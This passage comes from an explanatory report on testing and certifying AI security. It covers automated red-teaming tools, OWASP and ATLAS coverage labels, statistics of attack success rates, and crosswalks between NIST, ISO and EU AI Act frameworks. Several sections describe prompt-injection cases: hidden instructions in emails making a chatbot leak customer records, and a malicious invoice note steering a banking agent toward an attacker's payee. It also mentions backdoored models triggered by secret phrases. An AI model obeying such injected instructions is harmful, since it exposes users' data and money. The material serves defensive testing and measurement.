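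Certificates also make it easier to hold someone responsible. A named auditor has a reputation to lose, and the certifier can withdraw the certificate if the supplier lets its controls lapse. But buyers normally have no contract with the auditor, so after a breach their claim is against the supplier. AIUC itself tells financial institutions that they remain accountable for the systems they use, even when those systems are certified, and that relying on a few certifiers could create "correlated false confidence".

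The selection effect is useful to a buyer, though not to a researcher. If careful companies are more likely to seek certification, a certificate is a sign of a careful company even if earning it improved nothing. The sign is more reliable when certification takes careless companies much more money and effort than careful ones. When a careless supplier can buy help, close its gaps on paper and pass within two months, the certificate mostly separates suppliers by their willingness to pay. Certifiers could show that this isn't happening by publishing how many applicants fail.

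## Testing tools that report coverage of OWASP and ATLAS categories

A supplier such as Gistline can get a test report without hiring a tester. Free software can send a chatbot thousands of hostile inputs overnight and sort the results under the headings of the OWASP list or MITRE ATLAS. The reports use the same headings as many buyers' forms, but they are easy to misread.

### From a hostile input to a labeled result

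NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* (2026) describes three parts of an automated test. An attacking model writes hostile inputs suited to the application, the target system responds, and a grader, often another language model, decides from each response whether the attack succeeded. For the support chatbot, the attacking model would write complaints containing hidden instructions, and the grader would check the replies for other customers' records.

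The free tool garak uses probes to send prompts designed to cause a particular failure and detectors to check the responses for it, according to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*. Optional components rewrite the prompts first, for example by translating or encoding them. By default, garak collects five responses to each prompt, since a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. It then prints the number of acceptable responses for each pair of probe and detector. The example settings in NVIDIA's *Create an Auditor Configuration* include a threshold of 0.5 for counting a detector's score as a failure.

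Developers usually assign a framework label to each test before anyone runs the scan. The label therefore records what the test was meant to look for, which may differ from what it found.

### Three tools, their owners and their labels

NVIDIA and a community of volunteers maintain garak, which has more than 190 probes. Each probe carries tags from one or more schemes, including the OWASP LLM list, the EU AI Act and the Common Weakness Enumeration. Users can select probes by OWASP tag or group the results by framework. The tags come with the software, so the project's contributors decide which tags each probe gets. NVIDIA does not list ATLAS or NIST among the schemes.

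NVIDIA also uses garak on its own models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the company calling it a "highest-priority assessment of models before release". The paper still gave NVIDIA zero for open-ended red teaming by outsiders, on the grounds that a scanner catalogues known kinds of weakness and the criterion requires experts who can discover new ones.

Microsoft's AI Red Team develops PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Toolkit. According to *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), PyRIT supports attacks that span several conversation turns and can convert prompts into audio, images, video or files. Users need to know which attacks suit the target and how to configure them.

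People outside Microsoft can also label PyRIT tests. OWASP's *GenAI Security Crosswalk*, a project led by Emmanuel Guilherme Junior, includes PyRIT and garak tests matched to OWASP entries. The garak profiles in its file listing address only five of the ten entries on the LLM list, and the one PyRIT script for that list addresses prompt injection.

Promptfoo has 157 plugins, each of which generates tests for one kind of failure, and a set of strategies for delivering those tests. The OWASP preset runs the plugins that Promptfoo has assigned to each OWASP category. Promptfoo's *OWASP LLM Top 10* also mentions presets for NIST and the EU AI Act, and *Promptfoo*, an independent software guide, lists one for ATLAS.

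OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it would buy Promptfoo, and the independent guide describes the tool as now part of the company. In June, OpenAI (2026) recommended Promptfoo to users of its Evals product, which it was winding down. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, Webster and D'Angelo promised to keep the tool open source and said more than 350,000 developers had used it.

NVIDIA, Microsoft and OpenAI all develop AI models, and each now controls a tool that customers may use to test its products. This conflict of interest is milder than AIUC's because outsiders can read the tools' open-source code and look for tests that favor the owner.

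A smaller vendor, Dreadnode, explains its labeling rules in more detail. Dreadnode's *Compliance* describes a predefined set of labels for each attack, which the software applies to everything the attack finds. For example, an attack that tries to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions receives an OWASP label for system prompt leakage, an ATLAS label for direct prompt injection, a label from Google's framework and the NIST label "Measure". The NIST label adds almost no information, since any test is a measurement. Yet because Dreadnode treats Govern, Map, Measure and Manage as the NIST framework's four categories, a single attack could bring reported NIST coverage to 25%.

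### Ten of ten categories covered

Suppose the company with the support chatbot runs a scan and the summary reads "10 of 10 categories covered". The software ran 1,000 tests, of which 500 were on prompt injection, 5 on supply chain and 495 on the other eight categories. A category needs only one test to count as covered, so the summary would have been the same with a single supply-chain test.

Coverage in real tools is also uneven. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) reports 33 probe categories in garak, usually with one to five probes each. The total number of categories can also be unclear. Dreadnode illustrates its coverage bar with "17% coverage (1/6 categories)" for the OWASP LLM list, but the same page names ten categories, so covering one would be 10 percent.

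A category can count as "covered" even if no attack was attempted. PromptArmor's *OWASP Top 10 for LLM* advertises "10 / 10 OWASP categories covered" in its reports on AI suppliers. For unbounded consumption (letting users run up excessive computing costs), PromptArmor assesses the supplier's rate limits, quotas and policies. This may well be the right way to examine that risk, but a reader could easily mistake the figure for a test result.

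The attack success rate is the percentage of tests that succeed, and it counts each success equally, however harmful. For example, 50 of the 1,000 tests might succeed, a rate of 5 percent. In 40 of them the chatbot invents a delivery date, in 9 a hidden instruction makes it write in rhyme, and in the last it sends ten customers' records to a stranger. If the company corrects only the delivery dates and repeats the scan, the chatbot still leaks the records, even though the success rate falls to 1 percent and coverage remains ten out of ten.

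Severity, or how much damage a successful attack does, depends largely on the chatbot's permissions. A general-purpose tool can't judge severity from the chatbot's response alone, so someone who knows the application has to.

The success rate also depends on how the tester counts attempts. If each attempt has a 2 percent chance of working, a tester who counts every attempt separately will report about 2 percent. A tester who makes ten independent attempts at each goal, and records a success if any of them works, will report

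1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18

or 18 percent for the same chatbot. Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* puts the possible effect of such choices, together with the choice of prompts and the definition of success, at 50 percentage points or more. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, likewise argue that many published comparisons of success rates do not support the conclusions drawn from them.

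A low rate can even reflect a less capable model. In NVIDIA's example, ChatGPT was much more susceptible to prompts disguised by encoding than an older model was, probably because the older model often could not decode them.

### The rule of three

The scan found no successful attacks in its five supply-chain tests. The calculation for the law firm's 200 test contracts applies here too, and it has a convenient shortcut. If n independent tests produce no successes, the 95 percent upper limit on the true rate p is the solution of

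(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, if no attack succeeds in 100 tests, the true success rate could still be up to about 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. With 500 tests, the limit is about 0.6 percent. The rule is inaccurate for very small samples, but an exact calculation for five tests gives a limit of 45 percent. A report based on five supply chain tests could therefore correctly show a success rate of zero even if nearly half of such attacks would work.

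The tests must also be independent. With garak's default settings, 100 prompts produce 500 responses. If the model always responded to a given prompt the same way, the extra 400 responses would add no information, and the limit would be 3 percent instead of 0.6 percent. Real models' responses vary somewhat, so the right limit is between the two. Slight rewordings of one attack cause the same problem.

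Finally, the limit applies only to attacks like those in the test set. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that a fixed set understates what adaptive attackers can achieve.

### Categories that outside tests can reach

An outside tester can send inputs and see how the application responds, but cannot see how a developer trained the model or where its components came from. The table sorts the ten categories of the 2026 OWASP list by how much such a tester can learn about each. The scope of each category follows Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026).

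| Category and rank | Reach of outside tests | What still needs inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection (1) | Good | Stored memory, where an instruction can survive into later sessions |
| Sensitive information disclosure (2) | Good | Which data the application can reach |
| Misinformation (7) | Good, if the tester knows the correct answers | Other systems that act on a wrong answer |
| Hidden context exposure (8) | Good | Whether the hidden text contains passwords or other secrets |
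| Excessive agency (3) | Partial | The full list of tools and permissions |
| Unbounded consumption (6) | Partial | Spending caps and billing records |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses (9) | Partial | Access rules for the document store the chatbot searches |
| Improper output handling (10) | Partial | Code of the software that receives the output |
| Supply chain (4) | Poor | Origin and integrity of models, data and components |
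| Data and model poisoning (5) | Poor | Training data and records of who could change it |

Promptfoo acknowledges that it "can't directly prevent training data poisoning" but offers tests for the effects. The tests under its poisoning label check for harmful content, hallucination, and overreliance, which means accepting a user's false assumption. A model trained on clean data can fail all of these tests, and a poisoned model can pass them if it misbehaves only when the input contains a trigger phrase that the tester doesn't know. The hallucination and overreliance tests also make up Promptfoo's misinformation label, so a company can cover two OWASP categories with largely the same tests.

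For the supply chain category, Promptfoo recommends comparing model versions and inspecting model files with a scanner that looks for malicious code. *SkillSecurer* (2026) compares similar scanners from Cisco, NVIDIA and Tencent, which examine "skills", files that extend what an AI agent can do. The researchers gave each scanner the same skill files with planted injections. They then judged whether the evidence it reported concerned the planted injection, since a scanner could otherwise get credit for flagging the right file for the wrong reason.

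Records can also support an assessment organized by ATLAS technique. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026), an assessor inspects dependency lists, build logs and records of where components came from, then scores each control from 0 to 3. Fixed rules convert the scores into a feasibility level for each ATLAS technique.

Huang and colleagues applied this to five open-source projects. When they raised selected controls to the top score, a summary index of risk fell from 198 to 184 for one project and from 324 to 266 for another, though the worst-rated techniques stayed as feasible as before. This experiment changed only the scores, not the software, so it shows that the rules lower the index when control scores rise, not that the projects would be harder to break into. They also made some real changes in copies of the projects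 to check that the ratings respond to engineering work.

### Errors in judging success

Even where outside tests work well, the detector that decides whether an attack succeeded can be wrong. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) had eight automated judges decide which of 1,040 responses from two Llama models under attack were harmful. The judges were a search for refusal phrases, three trained classifiers and four GPT-4o prompts. One of the researchers labeled the same responses by hand and found 48 successful attacks, or 4.6 percent. When calculated separately for each model, the attack success rates reported by the judges ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 percent, while the hand labels gave 4.2 percent for one model and 5.0 percent for the other.

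A judge can produce roughly the right success rate while missing most of the successful attacks. OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged 58 responses, or 5.6 percent, about one percentage point above the human figure. But it missed 35 of the 48 successes and flagged 45 responses that the researcher considered harmless, many of them refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. A developer who used its results to decide what to fix would have looked mainly at harmless responses.

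The choice of judge could also change which model had the higher success rate. With one classifier, the rate was 4.4 percent for the older Llama model and 1.9 percent for the newer one. With OpenAI's classifier, the rates were 3.5 and 7.7 percent. The hand labels showed little difference between the two models. The cutoff for success also mattered. On one judge's five-point scale, the success rate was 4.6 percent when scores of 3 or higher counted and 1.3 percent when only a 5 did.

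The labels came from one person, the models are old, and the attacks were meant to produce harmful text rather than misuse a company's records. The eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses, and all found a second, much stronger attack more effective. Large differences in success rate are therefore fairly reliable, but differences of a few points may come from the choice of judge.

The rule of three also gives too low an upper limit when a detector misses successes. The classifier that favored the newer Llama model caught 27 of the 48 successes, or 56 percent. If a detector with that catch rate reports no successes in 100 independent tests, the upper limit on the true success rate is about 5 percent, not about 3 percent.

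### Four tools against the same applications

A tester can avoid some of these errors with an agent by checking what the agent did instead of judging what it wrote. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used this method in *GreyZone* to compare four tools, PyRIT, Promptfoo, Dreadnode and DeepTeam. They built 46 attack scenarios in ten open-source applications, including an e-mail assistant, an online shop and a banking assistant. Each tool tried each scenario three times. Separate software then checked sent messages, transactions and other records to see whether each attack had achieved its goal.

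PyRIT, Promptfoo and Dreadnode each succeeded in 35 of 138 runs (25.4 percent), and DeepTeam succeeded in 29 (21.0 percent). The tools did well against the e-mail assistant, the application most like the support chatbot. They made it leak secrets from earlier e-mails in 11 of 12 runs and send phishing messages in all 12.

Together, the four tools succeeded at least once in 18 scenarios, only three more than the best single tool. All four succeeded in 12 of those scenarios. In another four, only one tool succeeded, and it did so in only one run. A company that already uses one of these tools would probably gain little from adding another.

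In the banking, smart-home and server-management applications, no tool succeeded in any of 14 scenarios. Each scenario had only 12 runs across the four tools. Even if those runs were independent, 12 failures would be consistent with a true success rate as high as 22 percent. Zhou and colleagues warn that a negative result does not show the agent is secure.

In one banking run, for example, Promptfoo put a malicious note in an invoice, and the assistant chose the attacker as the payee and asked the user to confirm. The run ended there, and the researchers recorded the attack as a failure because no money had moved. Promptfoo had information about the confirmation step, but its note included nothing to get past it. A better attack might have succeeded, and so might this one if the user had confirmed without reading.

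The agents ran on two small models, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the rates may not apply to today's leading models. Some agents in the 28 unsolved scenarios may have had no weaknesses to find, so that count doesn't measure how many the tools missed. The comparison did not include Garak. Earlier research, summarized by Zhou and colleagues, also found that scanners for conversational models do not reliably detect successful attacks.

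### The case for the labels

A developer may find that a chatbot obeyed an instruction hidden in white text, while the company's risk register, its customer's questionnaire and its auditor's control all refer to prompt injection. Using the same label in the test report makes it easier to connect the finding to those documents. The report also needs to name the edition of the OWASP list, because "LLM03" meant supply chain in 2025 and means excessive agency in 2026.

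Labeled tests are also useful for regression testing, which means repeating the same tests after each change to see whether something got worse. Promptfoo recommends running its framework presets on every model upgrade. Because the tests stay the same, the company can see exactly which attacks have started to work and run those again. With newly written tests, chance could plausibly explain a rise in successful prompt injections from 10 to 20 out of 500. Cost is unlikely to prevent repeated testing. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, PyRIT's own use of a language model cost between half a cent and two cents per run, not counting the cost of running the target.

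Managers need the labels most because they don't have time to read a thousand transcripts. Dreadnode suggests using coverage to find categories that nobody has tested, and coverage is more reliable for this than as a sign of safety. An empty category is certainly untested, though the gap may be harmless. Promptfoo's *Types of LLM vulnerabilities* points out that a chatbot without separate user roles cannot have some access control failures. A filled category could contain five tests or five hundred. Toolmakers could make their summaries much harder to misread by printing the number of tests, the number of successes and the upper limit on the true success rate beside each label.

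## How crosswalks are built and where they fail

A crosswalk can connect a test result filed under an OWASP category to a risk register that follows the NIST AI RMF, or to an article of the EU AI Act. It saves a company from comparing hundreds of pages itself, but the company then relies on someone else's judgment about which items correspond.

### The OWASP crosswalk

OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), released in September, matches 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including NIST and ISO documents, MITRE ATLAS and the AI Act. Emmanuel Guilherme Junior, who also leads OWASP's work on data security for generative AI, created it and runs it as an open-source project. An earlier release, version 2.0, had 41 vulnerabilities, with ten from the LLM list, ten from a similar list for AI agents and 21 from a list of data security risks. The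 fourth list has ten entries if the other three kept their length.

The project maps every entry on a source list to every framework that seems applicable, which produced 67 files in version 2.0. According to OWASP, each file shows "which controls from framework X address vulnerability Y". Contributors use their judgment to choose those controls.

Anyone can propose a mapping or a correction using a standard template. Software checks that the files have the right sections, working links and correct counts, and a weekly script looks for changes in the source documents. Even so, OWASP gives the number of frameworks in version 2.0 as 17 in one place, 20 in another and 23 for the LLM list alone. More importantly, software can't verify that a control addresses the vulnerability it is mapped to, so a knowledgeable reader has to catch those mistakes. GenAI Security Crosswalk's *Security Policy*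 therefore treats an inaccurate mapping, such as a wrong citation of an AI Act article, as a security defect.

### Prompt injection in three frameworks

The crosswalk maps prompt injection to ATLAS, the NIST AI RMF and the AI Act, and the likely match in each is a different kind of entry.

The obvious counterpart in ATLAS is technique AML.T0051, which has the same name. MITRE limits it to prompts crafted by an adversary, so it is slightly narrower than OWASP's entry, which also covers accidental cases. Treating the two as equivalent would rarely lead a security team to make a mistake.

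The NIST AI RMF has no item for prompt injection. The closest is Measure 2.7, on evaluating a system's security and resilience, which applies just as much to a stolen password. In comments on a draft, the security company Adversa AI urged NIST to extend this subcategory and to base the testing on a threat model covering all relevant attacks, but the final subcategory is still one line. A company that already knows about prompt injection can use the mapping to place its tests under Measure 2.7, but it couldn't learn about the attack from Measure 2.7 alone.

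The most likely match in the AI Act is Article 15, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) groups it with NIST's "secure and resilient" characteristic and the security controls in ISO/IEC 42001. But Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems, and the support chatbot from the earlier examples probably isn't one. A bank's credit-scoring system is, and Dhiman gives December 2, 2027 as the date when its duties begin. The same crosswalk row can therefore refer to a rule that binds the bank but not the chatbot's owner.

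### NIST's method for describing relationships

These three matches would look identical in a table that listed only AML.T0051, Measure 2.7 and Article 15 beside prompt injection. *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024) identifies this as a common fault, because readers cannot tell whether two items are equivalent, overlap, or merely support each other. Its method, known as NIST IR 8477, is for anyone who submits a mapping to NIST's public collection.

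Mappers first write down who will use the mapping and why, which types of items it connects, its direction and how exhaustive it will be. Scarfone and colleagues recommend keeping the strongest direct relationships rather than listing every weak one, since a table in which nearly everything relates to everything else is useless.

The mappers then choose a style. The simplest, and the only one Scarfone and colleagues call a "crosswalk", records only that two items are related. It suits projects with little time and is useful for pointing readers to further reading. A structural mapping records that one item is part of another, as a subcategory is part of a category. It is fully objective but shows little about how the items work together.

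A supportive mapping records that one item helps achieve another, and it can also record how. The supporting item may be an example of how to achieve the other, an integral part of it, or a step that has to come first. For instance, an inventory of AI systems precedes testing because a company has to list its systems before it can test all of them. Holding refunds for human approval is an example of limiting what a chatbot can do, since the company could instead remove the chatbot's access to payments.

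The remaining style uses set theory. It treats each item as a set of contents and allows five relationships between items, shown here with numbers in place of contents.

| Relationship of A to B | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | A and B have the same content | A = {1, 2}, B = {1, 2} |
| Subset of | B contains all of A and more | A = {1}, B = {1, 2} |
| Superset of | A contains all of B and more | A = {1, 2}, B = {1} |
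| Intersects with | They overlap, and each has something the other lacks | A = {1, 2}, B = {2, 3} |
| No relationship | They share nothing | A = {1}, B = {2} |

Each relationship also needs one of three rationales. A syntactic rationale compares the wording, a semantic one compares the meaning, and a functional one compares the results of carrying out both items.

The choice of rationale can change which relationship a crosswalk records between two items. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and its Privacy Framework each have an item on managing identities and credentials, with almost the same text, but the Cybersecurity Framework's item applies to "users" and the Privacy Framework's to "individuals". The items intersect when compared by wording, because each contains a word that the other lacks. When compared by meaning, they are equal if the two documents use those words for the same people.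 If every user is an individual but some individuals are not users, the Cybersecurity Framework's item is a subset of the Privacy Framework's.

The two frameworks' next items cover physical access but differ in substance. The Cybersecurity Framework calls for managing and protecting physical access to assets, while the Privacy Framework calls for managing physical access to data and devices. NIST judged the first item to be a superset of the second on functional grounds.

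Set relationships work best between two documents of the same kind, such as two editions of a standard. They fit the OWASP crosswalk badly because a weakness and a control are different kinds of things, so neither can contain the other. A supportive relationship fits better if the mapper first restates the weakness as a goal, such as preventing prompt injection. Scarfone and colleagues define support as helping to achieve a goal "in whole or in part", so even a correct row may describe a control that contributes only a little to the goal.

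### Why mappings do not chain

People who have a mapping from A to B and another from B to C are often tempted to derive one from A to C. Suppose that the items contain these practices:

A = {1, 2, 3}, B = {3, 4, 5}, C = {5, 6}

Frameworks A and B share practice 3, and frameworks B and C share practice 5. Both mappings are correct, but A and C have nothing in common, so a company that carried out everything in A would have done nothing toward C.

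Measure 2.7 can produce the same error because it covers both testing a chatbot for prompt injection and checking whether someone has tampered with a model's training data. Chaining the two mappings would match prompt injection with data poisoning, although a filter for hostile e-mails does not protect training data.

Some combinations do chain. If everything in A is in B and everything in B is in C, then everything in A is in C. The table gives the strongest conclusion that follows in the common cases.

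| A to B | B to C | What follows for A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Any relationship | The same relationship as B to C |
| Subset | Subset | A is a subset of C |
| Intersects | Subset | Some overlap |
| Subset | Intersects | Possibly no overlap |
| Intersects | Intersects | Nothing |
| Subset | Superset | Nothing |

These rules assume that both mappings use the same rationale. If one mapper calls A and B equal because their wording is the same, and another calls B and C equal because they have the same practical effect, A and C may differ in both wording and effect. Scarfone and colleagues similarly warn that in supportive mappings, A may help with B in a different way than B helps with C, so users need to check each mapping's stated purpose.

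A plain list of related items does not allow even the safe combinations, because it omits how the items are related. Mappers can always reduce a detailed mapping to a plain list by deleting information, but to recover that information they have to redo the work.

### Pairwise mappings and hubs

Chaining is tempting because direct mappings are so numerous. The number of pairs among n frameworks is n(n − 1)/2, so 25 frameworks need

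25 × 24 / 2 = 300

separate mappings. With a common document in the middle, a hub, each framework needs only one mapping to the hub, or 25 in total. When a publisher revises one framework, the mappers have to update one table instead of 24.

NIST's collection works roughly like a hub, since every submission links a NIST publication to another document. OpenCRE, an OWASP project that links security standards through shared requirements, also uses a hub.

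Users of a hub get from one framework to another by chaining two mappings through a hub item. Hub items tend to be broad so that many frameworks can connect to them. The chain is therefore usually the least favorable case in the table, "subset, superset", in which two narrow items fall within the same broad hub item. This doesn't establish any relationship between the two narrow items.

Mapping frameworks through a hub also loses anything the hub has no category for. Ogbanufe and Agrawal (2026), in *Governing AI Threats Through Adversarial Threat Frameworks*, compared 52 case studies from ATLAS with the OWASP LLM list and found that OWASP's categories did not capture how attackers prepare. For example, an attacker might find out which model a company uses. ATLAS can record that as a step in the attack, but OWASP's list has no category for it because the list describes weaknesses in an application.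 If the OWASP list were the hub, that step would be lost in any mapping from ATLAS to another framework.

The OWASP crosswalk connects 25 frameworks through its own lists, which makes it easy to use for matching one framework's controls to another's. But one framework's rule on staff training and another's limit on a chatbot's permissions could both appear beside prompt injection. Both may help, but complying with the training rule does not restrict the chatbot's permissions.

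Even so, a hub is often the only practical choice, because few organizations could maintain 300 tables. A neglected direct mapping may also be less accurate than a well-maintained indirect one. A hub is safest when people use it to find passages to read, and riskiest when software uses it to award credit automatically.

### False matches

Many bad matches connect items of different kinds. In version 2.0, OWASP describes its NIST file as covering Govern, Map, Measure and Manage for each vulnerability on the LLM list, which matches weaknesses to processes. Managing any risk involves all four functions, so at that level every vulnerability has the same four matches, and the mapping doesn't distinguish prompt injection from misinformation. A company could also cite the AI committee it set up under Govern as its response to prompt injection without having fixed anything.

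A control can also look like a match for an AI risk because it solved a similar, older problem. The consultancy dig8ital tells security teams to read "prompt injection" as "input validation failure". Input validation checks that input has the expected form, such as a date in a date field, but a customer's email can contain any sentence, so an injected instruction can pass the check. dig8ital also equates excessive agency with giving a program more access than it needs. This is a much better match, because an ordinary access-management system can fix the problem. Companies can reuse many existing controls, as dig8ital says, but a team that trusted its whole list could rely on input filters alone to stop prompt injection.

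Matching a law to a voluntary practice can have legal consequences. Version 2.0's file on ISO/IEC 42001 for AI agents includes what OWASP calls an "EU AI Act compliance evidence table". An organization could sensibly reuse its ISO records to prepare for the law, but an ISO certificate does not establish that a particular system meets the law's requirements. Dhiman calls treating the certificate as proof of compliance "a category error with liability consequences."

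Dhiman traces such false equivalences to three differences among ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST AI RMF and the AI Act, including differences in legal status and in what they cover. ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organization's management system, the NIST framework covers the work of managing risk, and the AI Act covers particular systems and the companies that supply or use them. A company-wide policy on data quality may satisfy an ISO auditor, but the AI Act requires suitable data for each high-risk system.

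Finally, the AI Act and the NIST framework determine risk differently. The Act mostly assigns a risk level in advance, based on whether a system's purpose is on a list, while organizations using the NIST framework assess risk in context. A credit-scoring system can therefore be high-risk under the Act even if careful measurement finds little remaining risk. Dhiman recommends recording both results, because a low internal risk measurement doesn't remove the legal duty.

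A legislature can make a voluntary framework count toward compliance. Dhiman notes that Colorado's original AI law recognized the NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for a legal defense, until the state repealed and replaced that law in 2026. Once certain European standards are in place, systems that meet them will be presumed under Article 40 of the AI Act to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The publisher of a crosswalk cannot create these legal effects, because they come from the law.

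Differences in breadth cause trouble even between similar documents. LatticeFlow AI, which sells AI evaluation software, maps the ten OWASP risks to 40 controls, seven of them for prompt injection. One of the seven is to constrain the model's behavior through its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. OWASP itself advises companies to assume that attackers will get past those instructions. A company that counts a risk as covered once it has any matching control would need only this one. Requiring all seven could force a company to adopt controls its system doesn't need. A crosswalk can reduce the ambiguity by marking which controls are essential and which are alternatives.

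All these errors are harder to find when the people who build a crosswalk don't record their reasoning. Two independent web guides both map prompt injection to AML.T0051, but *Framework Mapping and Comparison* adds AML.T0043, a technique for crafting adversarial data, while *LLM Threat Coverage Atlas* adds AML.T0068, a technique for disguising prompts. The guides differ partly because the second covers a wider group of attacks. Both choices are defensible, since an attacker has to write the hostile text and may well disguise it, as with the white text in the support mailbox.

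Readers can at least check some of the reasoning behind the guides' links. The first guide has a column for the rationale, and the second has one for confidence notes, which show that some of its more detailed links came from keywords. Without such notes, readers could not tell whether a disagreement between the guides was deliberate or an accident of wording.

### Changed editions

A correct mapping can become wrong when a framework it covers is revised. OWASP's LLM list has ten entries in both the 2025 and 2026 editions, but only the first two kept their numbers in the new order, which SC Media reported.

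| Number | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| LLM01 | Prompt Injection | Prompt Injection |
| LLM02 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Sensitive Information Disclosure |
| LLM03 | Supply Chain | Excessive Agency |
| LLM04 | Data and Model Poisoning | Supply Chain |
| LLM05 | Improper Output Handling | Data and Model Poisoning |
| LLM06 | Excessive Agency | Unbounded Consumption |
| LLM07 | System Prompt Leakage | Misinformation |
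| LLM08 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Hidden Context Exposure |
| LLM09 | Misinformation | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses |
| LLM10 | Unbounded Consumption | Improper Output Handling |

A spreadsheet that stores only the numbers would now link the controls filed under LLM06, which cover a chatbot's permissions, to excessive computing costs. Software can update the numbers if the spreadsheet also records the edition.

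Updating a crosswalk after System Prompt Leakage is renamed Hidden Context Exposure requires human judgment. A system prompt is one kind of hidden context, but an application may also give its model retrieved documents or notes from earlier conversations that the user never sees. If the new entry covers all of these, as its name suggests, the old entry is a subset of it. A company that had removed every password from its system prompt could have dealt with the old risk and still have passwords in the chatbot's stored notes. Changing the name in the table without checking the control would hide that gap.

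Old editions stay in circulation for years. In a table of security controls from RAND, a research organization, LLM04 means "Model Denial of Service" and LLM06 means "Sensitive Information Disclosure". Both codes come from OWASP's first LLM list, and neither has the same meaning in the 2025 or 2026 edition. LLM06 has had three meanings in about three years. RAND prints the name beside each code, so a careful reader can still work out what it means.

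Parts of version 2.0 of the OWASP crosswalk are also out of date. It maps the 2025 LLM list and uses a superseded version (4.0.3) of OWASP's verification standard for web applications. OWASP also directs readers who need to comply with the AI Act "before August 2026" to the relevant file, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

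One file summary in version 2.0 refers to Articles 14, 15 and 52 of the AI Act. Article 52 was the transparency article in the Commission's original proposal, but transparency is in Article 50 of the final law. The reference to Article 52 is probably left over from the draft. If so, it is the sort of error the project asks readers to report.

OWASP now has to keep mappings up to date in two places, the crosswalk and the 2026 LLM list. The list has its own mappings to NIST, ATLAS and other documents, which OWASP says it expanded for this edition. If the list and the crosswalk ever match the same entry differently, users will need to know which one takes precedence.

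### Combining three documents into twelve controls

Some researchers merge the items they match. *UGAF-ITS* (Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal, 2026) combines 154 obligations into 12 controls for intelligent transportation systems, such as AI that coordinates traffic signals. The obligations include 55 from ISO/IEC 42001, 37 from the AI Act and 62 of the 72 subcategories in the NIST AI RMF.

A crosswalk could reduce paperwork. Butt and colleagues define 20 documents that an operator would keep as evidence, and 80 percent of these serve all three sources. For deployments that span vehicles, roadside equipment and the cloud, their software calculated 45.9 percent fewer documents than with a separate set for each source, which is consistent with a drop from 37 documents to 20. The size of the reduction depends on the researchers' own list of what the separate sets would contain, and it would be smaller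 for a company that already shares records between teams.

The software also reported average coverage of 91.7 percent for these deployments, but it calculated that figure from the researchers' own catalog. If they had assigned an obligation to the wrong control, the software would still have counted the obligation as covered. Butt and colleagues state that their results describe the structure of the catalog and do not show that an operator is ready to comply.

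The catalog preserves links from each control to the original clauses, which matters when 13 obligations share a control. If that control fails, an auditor can use the links to see which obligations may be affected. The auditor still has to check each obligation when the control works, because it could satisfy 12 of them and not the other one.

Dhiman keeps the differences between the same three sources more visible by using eight shared areas of governance and recording each source's view of risk separately. This approach is also untested in real organizations. Dhiman's tables show that consistent classification is hard even for one person. One table gives the subject of the NIST framework as the risk-management function, and another gives it as the AI system and its context of use. Either reading is reasonable, but they could lead to different mappings.

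### Agreement between mappers

If two qualified people independently map the same documents and produce very different tables, at least one table is unreliable. Researchers who sort text into categories check for this problem by categorizing the same text independently and measuring how often they agree.

Simple percentage agreement is misleading for crosswalks, because most pairs of items are unrelated. The ten OWASP categories and 72 NIST subcategories form 720 pairs. If two coders each mark 40 pairs as related but have only 20 of them in common, they still agree that 660 pairs are unrelated. Their overall agreement is then 680 out of 720, or 94 percent, even though each coder missed half of the pairs the other marked.

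Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce. It is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Each coder marks 40/720 of the pairs as related and 680/720 as unrelated, so chance agreement is

(40/720)² + (680/720)² ≈ 0.895

and kappa is (0.944 − 0.895) / (1 − 0.895), or about 0.47. Researchers often call a value like this moderate, and it is too low for a company to treat either table as settled.

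Such measurements are rare for AI security crosswalks. Ogbanufe and Agrawal summarize their results without an agreement figure, and Dhiman worked alone and had no second coder. Scarfone and colleagues recommend having other experts review a sample of a mapping to reduce individual bias. This helps, but reviewers who see someone else's answer tend to accept a plausible match they would not have chosen themselves. The OWASP project's review of proposed changes has the same limitation.

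The closest figures come from research on compliance tools. Butt and colleagues describe PASTA, which uses language models to evaluate AI systems against five policies. Its scores had a rank correlation of at least 0.626 with experts' judgments. Rank correlation measures whether two raters put items in a similar order, so a tool that always scored one point too high could still get a perfect result. Butt and colleagues also describe a study by Sovrano and colleagues, which found statistically significant agreement between AI-assisted documentation for the AI Act and the work of three legal experts. This agreement was unlikely to be due to chance, but it was not necessarily high. Neither study measured whether people agree on which items of two frameworks correspond.

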